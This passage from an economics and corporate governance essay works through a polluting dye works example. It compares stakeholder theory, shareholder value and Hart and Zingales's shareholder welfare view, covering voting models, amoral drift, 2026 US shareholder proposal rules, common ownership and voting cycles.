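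This part of the objection is much stronger, though a manager still can't find weights to defend a plan that is worse for everyone. And if the board announces in January that a job counts for $30, it can check in December whether he applied that figure. But stakeholder commitments seldom contain figures. In August 2019, for example, the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, promised to deliver value to all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, argue that this approach would make corporate leaders less accountable. A board willing to publish weights would also have to explain to its dyers why they count for less than its customers, or to its shareholders why they count for no more than anyone else.

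Jensen proposed "enlightened value maximization", in which managers study their relations with every important group, as Freeman recommends, but settle conflicts among the groups by choosing what most increases the firm's long-run value. That value includes the firm's debt as well as its shares. Including debt corrects one fault of maximizing share value alone, which is that a manager whose firm is close to insolvency can count gambling with the bank's money as a success.

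The compromise accepts the instrumental claim about stakeholders and rejects the normative one. Jensen's manager keeps his promise to the grower as long as he needs enough future crops, and may break it when he doesn't. The desert seller still leaves out the second refrigerator, because its benefit to his customers doesn't raise the value of his firm. Jensen's case for the single measure is strongest where a firm's profit roughly matches what it contributes to everyone. He recognized that the two differ when there are monopolies or externalities, which are also the cases in which people most want managers to consider someone besides investors.

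### Who counts in the two-process case

If the manager of the dye works adds up the gains and losses of everyone affected, the clean process comes out ahead, $100 to $90. Hart and Zingales call this total social surplus.

The result depends on including the people downstream, which some stakeholder theorists would not do. Magill and colleagues count only customers, workers and shareholders, and would have government handle harms spread widely across the economy. If prices and wages are the same under both processes, their formula ranks the dirty one first, by $150 to $100. Blair and Stout's board would probably also choose the dirty process, unless the people downstream had invested something in the works and so belonged to the team. On the economic argument, a firm should consider stakeholders because it needs their cooperation, and it does not need the cooperation of people who merely live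 downstream.

The moral argument covers them better, but it doesn't always support the choice that maximizes total surplus. Suppose the dirty process did only $40 of damage. Total surplus would then be $110 with the dirty process and $100 with the clean one, so a manager who maximized it would pollute the river without compensating anyone. Someone who believes that the works owes its neighbours clean water would say that the manager had wronged them, even though the shareholders gained more than the neighbours lost.

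It matters whether stakeholder theory gives managers an objective or a set of duties. Magill and colleagues give them an objective function. If a board adopted it and acted on it, someone who believes in group agents could say that it had become the firm's own aim. Blair and Stout give directors the task of arbitrating between stakeholders. Most moral versions of the theory give managers duties, such as keeping promises and not harming neighbours, and make no claim about the firm's own aim.

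Stakeholder theory partly avoids Jensen's objection if it is read as a set of duties. A judge owes fairness to both sides in a dispute, and nobody thinks she must therefore be maximizing something. But duties usually leave several options open. After paying the grower the promised amount and ruling out the dirty process, the manager may still have to choose between two clean recipes, one of which earns $5 more. If he may take the more profitable one, stakeholder theory amounts to the shareholder value view with more constraints. Friedman accepted constraints too, so the disagreement with him would then be about how many there are and whether a manager must respect them when the law doesn't require it.

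## The view that managers should maximize shareholders' welfare

Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that managers should run a business as its owners want, but they deny that owners want only money. They hold that managers should maximize shareholder welfare, which includes the shareholders' ethical and social concerns.

Hart and Zingales begin with how people spend their own money. Some people buy electric cars because they worry about the climate, or pay extra for fair-trade coffee that tastes no better. Someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company she partly owns to do the same. If a company has only one shareholder, nobody doubts that she may tell its directors to give up profit for a cleaner river. Hart and Zingales ask why this should change when she sells some of her shares.

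*The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites research finding that private companies do more to curb pollution than public ones. One would expect this if the owners of private companies pursue more than profit, but the two kinds of company may differ in other ways that affect how much they pollute.

### What shareholders can do for themselves

Friedman's followers can reply that a company should make as much money as it can and let its shareholders spend it on good causes. Suppose the dye works could give $20 to an orphanage. A woman who owns 10 of the 100 shares would then receive $2 less. If the works pays out the $20 instead, she can give her $2 to the orphanage, give it to another cause or keep it. The works is no better at giving money away than she is, so it loses nothing by leaving the decision to her.

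The river is different because the damage may be harder to undo than to prevent. The dirty process earns the shareholders an extra $50 and does $60 of damage. If someone could clean the river for $40, the shareholders could take the $50, pay for the cleaning and have $10 left. But removing the dye may cost $500 or be impossible, and then only the works can prevent the damage, by giving up the extra $50. The damage is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Hart and Zingales call an externality separable if shareholders can undo it at no extra cost. They think Friedman is right about separable externalities, but that many important ones are not separable. A Walmart shareholder who fears mass shootings could spend her dividends campaigning for gun control, but this might achieve less than Walmart would by not selling high-capacity magazines.

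In their 2022 paper, Hart and Zingales suggest limiting shareholders' involvement to issues on which the company has an advantage over individuals. The company may control a technology whose effects nobody else can reverse, as the dye works does. It may have market power, like the maker of a scarce vaccine, whose pricing determines who gets it. Or it may have political influence. In 2015 the company Angie's List cancelled a $40 million expansion in Indianapolis to protest a religious freedom law that critics said was aimed at gay people. The protest led to an amendment protecting them, which individuals acting separately would have found much harder to achieve.

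Friedman's other reply was that government should deal with externalities. Hart and Zingales agree that shareholders would want the highest market value if government charged companies fully for the harm they do. They doubt that government will do this, especially when the harm is global and many governments would have to act together. Some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are also hard to write into a regulation.

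### How a prosocial shareholder votes

A prosocial shareholder will give up some profit to avoid harm to others. Hart and Zingales represent how much she cares by a number λ between 0 and 1. At 0 she considers only her own money, and at 1 she counts a dollar of damage to outsiders as fully as a dollar of profit. If she owns a fraction α of the company, she values each process at

α[(1 − λ) × profit + λ × (profit − damage)] = α(profit − λ × damage).

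Let *d* be the damage the dirty process does. The clean process does none, so she votes for it if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ*d*.

The fraction α drops out because it multiplies both sides. For the dye works the condition is 100 > 150 − 60λ, so she votes for the clean process if λ is above 5/6. Suppose she owns 10 shares and her λ is 0.9. Her part of the profit is $10 under the clean process and $15 under the dirty one. She takes 0.9 × $6 off the $15 for the damage, leaving $9.60, so she votes for the clean process. If her λ were 0.5, she would value the dirty process at $12 and vote for that.

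In this model, no shareholder votes for a process that yields both less profit and less total surplus. Friedman's view of charity also follows as a special case. If avoiding $50 of damage costs $50 of profit, the company is in effect giving away its shareholders' money, and no shareholder with a λ below 1 will vote for that.

The model gives only qualified support to the common claim that competition drives out good conduct. Suppose the works can dye 100 bolts, at a cost of $8.50 each with the dirty process and $9 with the clean one. At a price of $10, the profits are $150 and $100, so choosing the clean process costs the shareholders $50. If competition pushes the price down to $8.80, the dirty process earns $30 and the clean one would lose money, so the only harmless choice is to close. Closing costs the shareholders only $30, and anyone with a λ above 1/2 will vote for it. Hart and Zingales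 admit that this leaves a lot out. Shareholders may care about the workers' jobs, or may become less generous as they become poorer. And if the works has one large rival that uses a dirty process, closing may only send its customers to that rival.

### Why a small holding makes generosity cheap

The 2017 model assumes that a person who owns 1 percent of a company feels responsible for 1 percent of the damage. In 2022 Hart and Zingales drop this assumption, and a voter now considers the whole effect of the decision on other people, including her fellow shareholders. Let *s* be her fraction of the shares, *δ* the profit the company gives up and *h* the harm it avoids. She votes for the clean process if

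−*sδ* + λ[*h* − (1 − *s*)*δ*] > 0.

The first term is her own loss. The bracket is what outsiders gain minus what the other shareholders lose. At the dye works *δ* is $50 and *h* is $60, so the λ she needs depends on how much she owns.

| Shares held, out of 100 | Her own loss | Net gain to others | λ needed to vote clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | $60 | 5/6 |
| 50 | $25 | $35 | 5/7 |
| 10 | $5 | $15 | 1/3 |
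| 1 | $0.50 | $10.50 | 1/21 |

A sole owner needs the same λ as before, but someone with one share needs very little concern for others, because her vote costs her only 50 cents. As holdings shrink, almost anyone who cares about others at all will vote for whichever process has the larger total surplus.

This result is much more hopeful, but it depends heavily on the changed assumption. In 2017 Hart and Zingales had scaled the damage down in proportion to a shareholder's holding so that it wouldn't overwhelm a small shareholder's interest in profit. Votes at real companies don't clearly favour either version. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, report that 20 percent of environmental and social proposals won a majority in 2021, up from 3 percent in 2016. Most still failed, although funds cast many of the votes and may not have followed their investors' wishes. The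 proposals that passed often required little. In 2021, for example, 64 percent of ExxonMobil's shareholders voted to ask the company to describe how its lobbying fitted with the Paris climate agreement. That shows some concern, but not that they would give up a third of the profit, as the clean process at the dye works requires.

A majority vote can also differ from the choice that maximizes shareholders' welfare. Suppose three people own equal parts of the dye works, two with a λ of 0.9 and one with a λ of 0. The first two vote for the clean process, which each values at about $7 more than the dirty one. The third loses about $17. The winners couldn't compensate him and still come out ahead, so by this test the dirty process is better for the shareholders as a group. Hart and Zingales acknowledge this problem, but they accept a vote as a reasonable second-best because people may not report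 honestly how much they care.

### Why she must feel responsible

In both versions, a shareholder counts the damage only when she feels responsible for the decision. Hart and Zingales compare her to someone who may pick up litter she dropped by accident but walk past litter that somebody else dropped. They also assume that the damage affects her choice but not how well off she feels afterwards, so she gets no lasting satisfaction from having done right.

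Broccardo and colleagues defend this last assumption with the case of a doctor deciding whether to be vaccinated early in a pandemic. Vaccination involves trouble and risk that she values at −30, but gives her protection worth 20 and others protection worth 100. If her λ is 0.5, she scores it at 20 − 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 40 and gets vaccinated. But if 40 measured how well off she ended up, the pandemic would have made her better off. It is more sensible to say that she chose to end up 10 worse off.

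The assumption about responsibility is meant to explain why people who would vote against pollution still pay full price for shares in polluting companies. If they disliked merely owning such shares, they would pay less for them, and a manager who wanted a high share price would have a reason to clean up. Hart and Zingales think it is too optimistic to expect this. They cite an experiment by Lazear and colleagues in which half the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share money. In another study, by DellaVigna and colleagues, between 10 and 25 percent of households didn't answer the door when warned that a fund-raiser might visit. These findings support the idea that people's generosity depends on facing a choice, though neither study involved investors.

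### Amoral drift

If shareholders care about the river only when they feel responsible for it, a takeover can lead the dye works to pollute it even if most of them object. Suppose everyone expects the board to use the clean process, so each of the 100 shares sells for $1. A bidder who cares only about money offers $1.20 for every share. He adds that if he gets more than half the shares, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $1.10.

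A woman with one share wants the works to stay clean, but she will sell:

1. If the bid is going to fail, she can sell to him for $1.20 and buy a share back for $1.
2. If the bid is going to succeed, she gets $1.20 by selling now and $1.10 by holding out.
3. Her one share will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she hardly feels responsible for the river.

The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bid succeeds, even if all of them would have voted against it. The bidder pays at most $120 for a company that earns $150 with the dirty process.

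No one profits from buying a dirty company to make it clean. If the works is dirty, its shares sell for $1.50 and nobody will take less. A rich woman who cares about the river could buy them all for $150 and switch to the clean process, but she would then own a company worth $100. She would vote for the clean process if asked, but she won't pay $50 to bring about the vote and would rather someone else did. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". Bidders turn clean companies into dirty ones but never the reverse, so public companies end up doing more harm than their own shareholders would like.

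Voting removes this asymmetry. Nobody has to buy the company to change its process, and because a shareholder's vote matters only if it is decisive, she has reason to vote as though the outcome depended on her. In the 2017 model, the works will be clean if shareholders with a λ above 5/6 hold more than half the votes, and dirty if those with a λ below 5/6 do.

The bid described here would be hard to make today. Delaware court decisions have made it difficult, perhaps impossible, for a bidder to force out the remaining shareholders at a price well below his first offer. If both prices are $1.20, a shareholder who expects the bid to succeed gains nothing by selling early. Many companies can also adopt a poison pill, which makes it ruinously expensive to buy a large stake without the board's consent. In practice, this makes the bidder seek a shareholder vote. Hostile bids are now rare. Activist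 investors, who buy a small stake and press for change, also need other shareholders' votes. Hart and Zingales conclude that the drift may be weaker than it was, and that it continues because boards and fund managers believe they have a duty to maximize market value.

The drift also depends on the shareholders' morality. Consequentialists judge an act only by its results, so a consequentialist shareholder would feel as guilty about pollution she failed to stop as about pollution she caused. In the model, her guilt is still proportional to her shareholding. She will take over a polluting factory only if the $50 she loses is less than αλ × $60. Even with a λ of 1, she would need to own more than five-sixths of the company already, so the drift remains for ordinary investors.

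A shareholder who follows Kant acts only on a rule she could want everyone to follow, so she asks what would happen if all the shareholders sold. At $1.20 a share they would gain $20 in total and the damage to the river would be $60, so she sells only if her λ is below 1/3. If everyone had a λ of 1, no bidder could take over a clean company if the takeover would do more harm than good. But Hart and Zingales point out that such people would also never shirk at work or overcharge for a used car, and most of economics would have to be rewritten.

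### Ways to keep a company clean

A founder who wants the dye works to stay clean after she sells her shares could write the clean process into its charter. But the rule will cover only circumstances she foresaw, and not, for example, a new process that pollutes the air instead. A court also may not enforce the rule if later shareholders want to change it. Or she could write a general mission to protect the environment, as the founders of an American benefit corporation do. Hart and Zingales doubt that shareholders could enforce it. Courts rarely second-guess directors who claim to be pursuing market value, and "shareholder welfare" is a vaguer standard.

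A founder could also issue two classes of shares and keep the class with most of the votes, as the founders of Google and Facebook did. This protects the river for as long as she controls the company and cares about the river, but it also means the other shareholders can't remove her if she runs the works badly. Appointing a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors has the same fault. Hart and Zingales think that arrangement suits a charitable foundation, whose main task is to decide who gets the money, better than a business, where incompetence does more harm. A foundation can also own a large block of a business's shares, as the Carlsberg Foundation does.

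Directors can ask shareholders whether they would give up some of their return to keep the river clean, and online this costs little. Shareholders could also decide the broad outlines of policy by binding vote. Neither method depends on the founder's foresight or her successors' loyalty. To keep out frivolous proposals, Hart and Zingales suggest requiring the support of perhaps 5 percent of the shares before a question goes to a vote. They would also let a company's by-laws stop managers from campaigning with company money, because a question such as whether to sell high-capacity magazines is a matter of preference, not managerial expertise.

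The difficulty is that most people now own shares through funds. When Friedman wrote in 1970, households held 80 percent of publicly traded American shares directly, but by 2017 they held 27 percent. Someone whose fund owns 500 companies can't study every ballot. Hart and Zingales describe three ways around this:

- The fund lets each investor direct the votes on her part of the shares. She can save herself the work by choosing a ready-made set of guidelines, such as those that the advisory firm ISS publishes for Catholic or climate-minded investors.
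- The fund asks its investors how they would vote and then combines the answers.
- The fund announces a policy in advance. A "light green" fund might back any proposal that cuts carbon emissions for up to $100 a ton, while a "dark green" one would go up to $200.

Investors have the least to do when a fund has a stated policy, because they choose once and can leave if they change their minds. A stated policy works better for questions that can be answered with a price per ton than for questions nobody foresaw. It also doesn't help people in a compulsory pension plan, who can't leave. Hart and Zingales think a vote within the fund is the only workable method for these people.

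### Selling the shares or using the votes

Many people who object to a company's conduct sell its shares or stop buying its products. Broccardo and colleagues call this exit and compare it with voice, which means voting or pressing managers to change. In their model, each firm can avoid the damage it causes by paying a fixed cost.

Exit works by making a dirty firm less valuable. Using the clean process lowers the dye works' market value by $50, so a manager who maximizes market value will switch only if boycotts or share sales would lower it by more than that. But when concerned investors sell, the price dips, and investors who care only about money buy the cheaper shares. If the price settles at $1.45 a share, staying dirty has cost the works $5 in market value. The sellers have also given up their votes to buyers who are less likely to vote for the clean process.

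Broccardo and colleagues show that if most investors are even slightly socially responsible and own many small holdings, voting leads to the best outcome for society. This extends the result in the last row of the table to every firm in the economy. Exit achieves the same outcome only if everyone is significantly responsible. Nobody sells and no firm changes unless the most concerned investors would each be willing to pay most of the clean-up cost themselves. Exit can also push firms into clean-ups that cost more than the damage they prevent, because a person's willingness to join a boycott doesn't depend in any simple way on whether the clean-up is worthwhile.

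If most investors are purely selfish, however, a vote changes nothing. Exit is then more effective, because a committed minority can make a dirty firm less valuable without anyone else's agreement, though it generally falls short of the best outcome. So the case for voice over exit depends on what most shareholders want and whether they get to vote.

### American rules on shareholder proposals in late 2026

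Before its annual meeting, a company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which explains the matters up for a vote, and a card for voting without attending. Since 1942 a federal rule, now called Rule 14a-8, has let shareholders put their own proposals into these materials at the company's expense. According to Mayer Brown's *Shareholder Proposals, The Delaware Way* (2026), a shareholder needs between $2,000 and $25,000 of stock, depending on how long she has held it. The proposals are usually advisory, so the board can ignore the result.

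Hart and Zingales criticized the rule long before the present dispute, because it lets companies leave out proposals about "ordinary business". When only the company can prevent a harm it causes, the harm usually comes from what it makes or sells, which is its ordinary business. Walmart used this exclusion to keep a proposal about dangerous products off its ballot. Since the 1970s there has been an exception for significant policy questions, but companies and shareholders still fight over which proposals qualify.

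Companies that wanted to leave out a proposal used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rule, and companies and shareholders generally accepted the answer. The staff stopped giving substantive answers in November 2025. On 14 August 2026 they stopped responding at all, though companies must still give notice of what they intend to exclude, as Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) explains. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counts 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19 percent fewer than in 2025. Social proposals fell from 209 to 141 and environmental ones from 110 to 75, while governance proposals rose by about 21 percent. Social and environmental proposals may have fallen because shareholders thought companies were more likely to exclude them, but their numbers had already been falling for several years. Shareholders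 brought six lawsuits over exclusions, after decades with hardly any.

On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish the rule. It argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave it and has discouraged states from making their own rules. The public comment period ended on 20 November. BCLP considers adoption likely and lawsuits possible (*SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, 2026). In early December abolition was still a proposal, and Mayer Brown expects the existing rule to govern the 2027 proxy season.

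If the SEC rescinds the shareholder proposal rule, a shareholder will generally have to prepare and send her own materials unless state law or her company gives her a right to use the company's, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). That is a large expense for someone whose own gain from the vote may be a few cents. Even if she canvasses the other shareholders herself, a related amendment would let the company vote the proxies it holds on her proposal, except those from shareholders who tick a box to prevent it.

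If the SEC abolishes its rule, Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, may partly replace it. On 9 November a council of the state's bar association published a draft law that would take effect only in that case. It would allow three advisory proposals a year at companies worth $100 billion or more, two at those worth at least $50 billion, one at those worth at least $30 billion, and none at smaller companies. A shareholder would need $250,000 of stock, or could join with up to nine others who together hold $1 million.

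The draft law's one real attraction for Hart and Zingales's purposes is that it does not exclude proposals about ordinary business, so shareholders of a very large retailer could vote on what it sells. But a smaller company can also pollute a river, and its shareholders would have no right to make even an advisory proposal about it. Skadden's *Delaware Proposes Statutory Framework For Precatory Stockholder Proposals* (2026) notes that the law would be the only route for such proposals at Delaware companies.

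On 2 December the SEC said in guidance that an investment adviser and its client may agree not to vote the client's shares, to copy how other shareholders vote, or to pass the decision to the fund's own investors. According to K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026), the guidance focuses on index funds and other passive funds. Passing votes through to investors is one of the remedies Hart and Zingales propose. If large funds abstain instead, their investors will have no say, and the remaining votes will carry more weight.

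Under all of these changes, a board could still ask its shareholders what they want, and the Delaware draft would still let it put any proposal to a vote. But shareholders could lose a cheap way to raise a question that the board would rather avoid, which they need most when their wishes differ from the managers'.

### Whose welfare counts

Shareholders' voting power depends on their wealth, because at most companies each share carries a vote. A person with 51 of the dye works' 100 shares outvotes 49 people with one each. In the 2022 model, a large holder also loses more from the clean process, so she must care more about others before she will vote for it. If the 51-share holder has a λ of 0.5, she chooses the dirty process, even though everyone else would choose the clean one with no more concern for others than she has.

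Hart and Zingales can reply that no outcome is neutral, because a manager who pollutes overrides the shareholders who object, and that maximizing market value is no more democratic than holding a shareholder vote. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that maximizing profit avoids taking sides, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that citizens, with one vote each, should decide what happens to the river.

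The people downstream have no vote unless they own shares, so their protection depends on how much the shareholders care about them. Even a shareholder with a λ of 1, the most generous in the model, would vote to pollute if the dirty process did only $40 of damage, and the model doesn't require the works to compensate anyone. Shareholders may also disagree about what counts as harm. Hart and Zingales give the example of a company that distributes an abortion pill, which some shareholders would regard as a great benefit and others as a great evil. A shareholder vote can therefore improve on maximizing market value where the law doesn't address a harm, but people whom the company harms still need the law.

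Finally, managers may use ethics as an excuse for self-dealing. For example, a manager who overpays his brother for dyes may say that he is supporting local suppliers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* (2017) gives the natural reply that shareholders choose the social aim by a vote, so the manager can't invent one to suit himself. If they have voted only for a clean river, the vote gives him no excuse for paying his brother's prices.

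In this respect, a rule of shareholder welfare could constrain managers more than present American practice does. Hart and Zingales point to principles published by the American Law Institute, which allow a chief executive to take ethical considerations into account but don't require it. He can therefore follow his own conscience and ignore his shareholders', even though nobody chose him for his ethical views. A shareholder vote would only partly correct this, because shareholders usually depend on the manager to tell them what each choice would cost. A manager who dislikes the clean process can report that it would lower profit by $70 when the true figure is $50. The reported loss would then exceed the damage, so even a shareholder with a λ of 1 would vote for the dirty process.

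## Whether shareholders' wishes can be combined into one objective

A manager can serve shareholders by raising market value or by pursuing their welfare more broadly. In both cases, he needs to combine their wishes into one ranking of the plans open to him. Fisher's separation result gives conditions under which owners with different tastes all favour the most valuable plan. Real companies often don't meet those conditions, and their owners can then disagree even if each cares only about her own money.

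### Owners who are also customers

Suppose the only kettle seller in a town raises its price by $1. A thousand people still buy, so the company collects $1,000 more from them. It loses $500 of profit on people who no longer buy, so its total profit rises by $500. Whether an owner favors the increase depends on how much of the company she owns and whether she needs a kettle.

| Owner | Gain as owner | Loss as buyer | Net |
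|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 0.1%, buys a kettle | $0.50 | $1 | −$0.50 |
| Owns 0.1%, buys none | $0.50 | $0 | +$0.50 |
| Owns 1%, buys a kettle | $5 | $1 | +$4 |

If each of the thousand buyers owned 0.1 percent of the company, its shareholders would unanimously reject a plan that raised its profit. Under the plan, they would pay the extra $1,000 to themselves and lose the $500 that the company now earns from the customers it would drive away.

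The general result comes from Farrell (1985), in *Owner consumers and efficiency*, and Gans, Leigh and colleagues (2018), in *Inequality and Market Concentration, When Shareholding is More Skewed than Consumption*, restate it formally. Suppose each of *n* identical buyers takes *x*(*p*) units at a price of *p*, the company's profit is π(*p*), and an owner holds a fraction α of the shares. A small price rise costs her *x*(*p*) as a buyer, per dollar of increase, and brings her απ′(*p*) as an owner. Her favourite price is therefore the one at which

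απ′(*p*) = *x*(*p*).

If α is 1/*n*, this price equals marginal cost, as under full competition. An owner with a larger fraction wants a higher price, and one who never buys the product wants the price that maximizes profit. Farrell found that all the owners want the competitive price only if each owner's fraction of the company equals the fraction of its output she buys.

Americans' share ownership is far from proportional to their spending. Gans and colleagues calculate that in 2016 the fifth of families with the highest incomes spent about as much as the bottom three-fifths but held 13 times as much corporate equity, up from six times as much in 1989. The families with most of the shareholder votes therefore tend to gain more from high prices than other families, who do most of the buying.

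Even a large owner who buys the product will usually want it priced slightly below the most profitable level. A small cut from that level costs the company almost nothing, because extra sales nearly make up for the lower price, but it saves every buyer money. *What Do Shareholders Want?*, a recent paper in *Management Science*, estimates that a 10 percent price cut at a typical grocery chain would reduce profit before fixed costs by about 1 percent, while customers would gain about 20 times what the chain lost.

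Owners who work for the company face a similar conflict. Hart and Zingales mention the General Motors shareholder who works there and wants wages above the level that maximizes profit. Even a company that is tiny compared with the economy can have this kind of power over its owners. Azar and Vives (2018) point out that neither General Motors nor Walmart has ever employed more than 1 percent of the American workforce, but that such firms may be large employers in local labour markets.

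Although these owners disagree about price, a majority vote gives the manager a definite instruction. An owner's favourite price rises with her holding, so the votes can be ordered from the lowest favourite price to the highest. The price favoured by the owner who casts the middle vote will then beat any other.

### Profit measured in bread or in cloth

When a company can influence prices, the plan with the highest profit may depend on what one measures profit in. Therefore, telling the manager to maximize profit and leaving the owners to spend it as they like may not remove the need to consider the owners' tastes.

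Suppose an island has two goods, bread and cloth, and one company makes all the cloth. Each bolt costs the company one loaf in wages, and it is choosing between two prices.

| Price of a bolt | Bolts sold | Profit in loaves | Profit in bolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loaves | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 loaves | 40 | 120 | 30 |

The high price is more profitable if profit is measured in bread, and the low price is more profitable if it is measured in cloth. Measuring profit in money doesn't settle which price is better. If the islanders' coins always buy the same amount of bread, the high price earns more coins, and if they always buy the same amount of cloth, the low price does. Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (2000), in *Objectives of an Imperfectly Competitive Firm*, credit this discovery to Gabszewicz and Vial in 1972 and to Hildegard Dierker and Grodal in 1986. A company too small to affect any price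 doesn't have this problem, because a bolt of cloth is worth the same number of loaves whatever the company does.

*The price normalization problem in imperfect competition* (Grodal and Dierker, 1999) proposes using what the shareholders actually buy as the measure. A plan maximizes their "real wealth" if no other plan would let them, as a group, afford the same purchases with something left over. Suppose the cloth company's owners live on its profit. At the high price they have 120 loaves to spend, and they buy 12 bolts and 72 loaves. The high price fails the test, because at the low price the same purchases would cost 96 loaves and they would have 100. If they would buy 20 bolts and 60 loaves at the low price, the low price passes, because those purchases would cost 140 loaves at the high price and they would have only 120.

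An advantage of this test is that the manager needs to know only what his shareholders buy, not how much they enjoy it. But it treats the shareholders as one household. An owner who eats bread and never buys cloth benefits more from the high price, and nobody compensates her when the company chooses the low one. Dierker and colleagues acknowledge that individual owners may prefer the plan their test rejects.

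I doubt the choice of measure makes much difference for most companies. The owners of the dye works buy thousands of goods, and the works affects the prices of very few of them, so profit measured in an ordinary week's shopping would be close to profit measured in dollars. The problem is serious for a company whose product takes up a large part of its owners' spending. The problem also shows that "maximize profit" isn't a neutral instruction, because a manager has to know something about the owners before he can follow it.

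### Risks that nobody can trade

Owners can also disagree because they need money in different circumstances. Suppose a farmer and a hotel-keeper each own half of a company that must plant either barley or rice. Half the barley crop would bring $100 in a dry year and $40 in a wet one. For rice, the amounts would be reversed. The farmer would prefer barley because the farmer's own harvest fails in dry years, and the hotel-keeper would prefer rice because guests stay away in wet ones.

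If people can trade claims on the weather, both owners will want the more valuable crop. Suppose a claim to $1 in a dry year sells for 60 cents and a claim to $1 in a wet year for 40 cents. Half the barley is worth $76 and half the rice $64. The hotel-keeper needs money in wet years, but he still votes for barley because he can sell $60 of his dry-year income for $36 and buy $90 of wet-year income with it. He ends up with $40 in a dry year and $130 in a wet one, which is better than the rice would have given him.

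Now suppose nobody sells such claims. A dollar in a dry year is worth 60 cents today to the farmer, and a dollar in a wet year is worth 5 cents. The same dollars are worth 40 cents and 55 cents, respectively, to the hotel-keeper. If the company is expected to plant barley, both owners value half of it at $62. If it were expected to plant rice instead, the farmer would value half of it at $29 and the hotel-keeper would value half at $71.

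The two owners agree about barley because if one had valued shares in the barley company more highly, he would have bought some from the other. More generally, according to *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025), owners agree about the value of anything they can put together from securities already on the market, and may disagree about anything else.

Economists have proposed several tests of whether a plan has the owners' support. A plan passes one test if no owner would change it if he could do so alone. Neither crop passes, because the hotel-keeper would change barley to rice and the farmer would change rice to barley. A plan passes Jacques Drèze's test if the owners couldn't all gain by switching to another plan, even with payments among themselves. Barley passes, because the hotel-keeper would gain only $9 from rice, too little to cover the farmer's $33 loss.

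Companies don't arrange such payments, so the hotel-keeper's support for barley is hypothetical. The manager would also have to know what money in each kind of year is worth to each owner. Ventura (2004), in *Investment Decisions and Normalization with Incomplete Markets*, showed that the result of Drèze's test can depend on the good used to express these private values, so the problem of bread and cloth arises here too.

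What shareholders want also depends on when they own the shares. An owner who will sell her shares before the harvest wants whatever raises their price now, while the buyer wants whatever crop suits him. Zierhut and Hara therefore distinguish tests that apply before the sale from tests that apply after it.

Hart noted that even when every company is negligible in size, so that owners agree on market value as the goal, they may disagree about how to pursue it. The farmer and the hotel-keeper could both tell the manager to make the shares as valuable as possible but disagree about what investors would pay for a crop that no company has planted before.

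### Owners of several companies

Many shareholders own parts of competing companies, often through funds that hold shares in a whole industry. An investor like this may care only about money and still not want each company to maximize its own market value.

Suppose the dye works could cut its price and take customers from its one rival. The cut would add $30 to the works' profit and take $50 from the rival's. Someone who owns shares only in the works wants the cut, but a fund that owns a fifth of each company doesn't, because it would gain $6 from the works and lose $10 from the rival.

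If a fund owns a fraction *a* of the works and *b* of the rival, it wants the works to maximize

works' profit + (*b*/*a*) × rival's profit.

If the works served this fund alone, it would give a dollar of its rival's profit a weight of *b*/*a*. The fund opposes the price cut if this weight is above 0.6.

When a company has many owners, someone has to decide how much each of them counts. A common assumption is that an owner counts in proportion to her shares. The weight on the rival's profit is then

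Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / Σ*aᵢ*²,

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are owner *i*'s fractions of the works and the rival, and the sums run over all the owners of the works.

Under this formula, the works could treat its rival's profit almost as its own even when the owners of most of its shares would prefer it to compete. Suppose the fund owns 20 percent of each company, and thousands of small investors with no stake in the rival hold the other 80 percent of the works. Their individual holdings are so small that the squares add up to almost nothing, so the weight is close to 1. If one family with no stake in the rival held 40 percent of the works, the weight would fall to 0.2, and the works would cut its price.

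According to *What Do Shareholders Want?*, work by Azar and others in 2018 and by Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson in 2021 argues that overlapping ownership leads companies to include other companies' profits in their objectives. Economists dispute this. Ownership records can be used to estimate how much weight a company would give those profits if it served its owners' whole portfolios, but they don't show whether it does. The manager of the dye works probably owns no shares in the rival, and no fund may ever have asked him to compete less aggressively with it.

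A possible answer is that the manager doesn't need to be asked, because he has less reason to start a price war if his pay depends only weakly on the works' profit. *What Do Shareholders Want?* also cites a 2023 study by Antón and others, which found that top managers have weaker performance incentives where common ownership is greater. That fits the theory, but funds that took little interest in managers' pay might produce the same pattern.

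Hart and Zingales see that if companies served diversified owners, competitors could act like a monopoly without any agreement that a court could punish, but companies would also stop harming one another. If the $60 of damage from the dirty process fell on a fishery that the works' shareholders owned in the same proportions, they would want the clean process for the money alone, because it would leave them with $100 instead of $90. So making the shareholders as rich as possible can differ from making the company as valuable as possible, and a manager can't do the first without knowing what else the shareholders own.

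### Votes that go in a circle

If owners disagree, they could vote. A vote gives a definite answer in the kettle company, but that result depends on how its owners disagree.

Suppose Dina, Emil and Farah each own a third of the dye works. They are considering three plans: the clean process, the dirty process, and the dirty process with a $40 gift to an orphanage, which would leave $110 of profit.

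- Dina cares most about the river. If the works is going to pollute it anyway, she would rather have the money and choose her own charities. She ranks the plans clean, dirty, gift.
- Emil wants as much profit as possible. He ranks them dirty, gift, clean.
- Farah cares most about the orphans, and after them the river. She ranks them gift, clean, dirty.

Dina and Farah prefer clean to dirty. Dina and Emil prefer dirty to the gift. Emil and Farah prefer the gift to clean. Each plan loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no best plan, even though each owner's ranking is consistent. The majority's preferences are inconsistent here, as its judgments are in the discursive dilemma.

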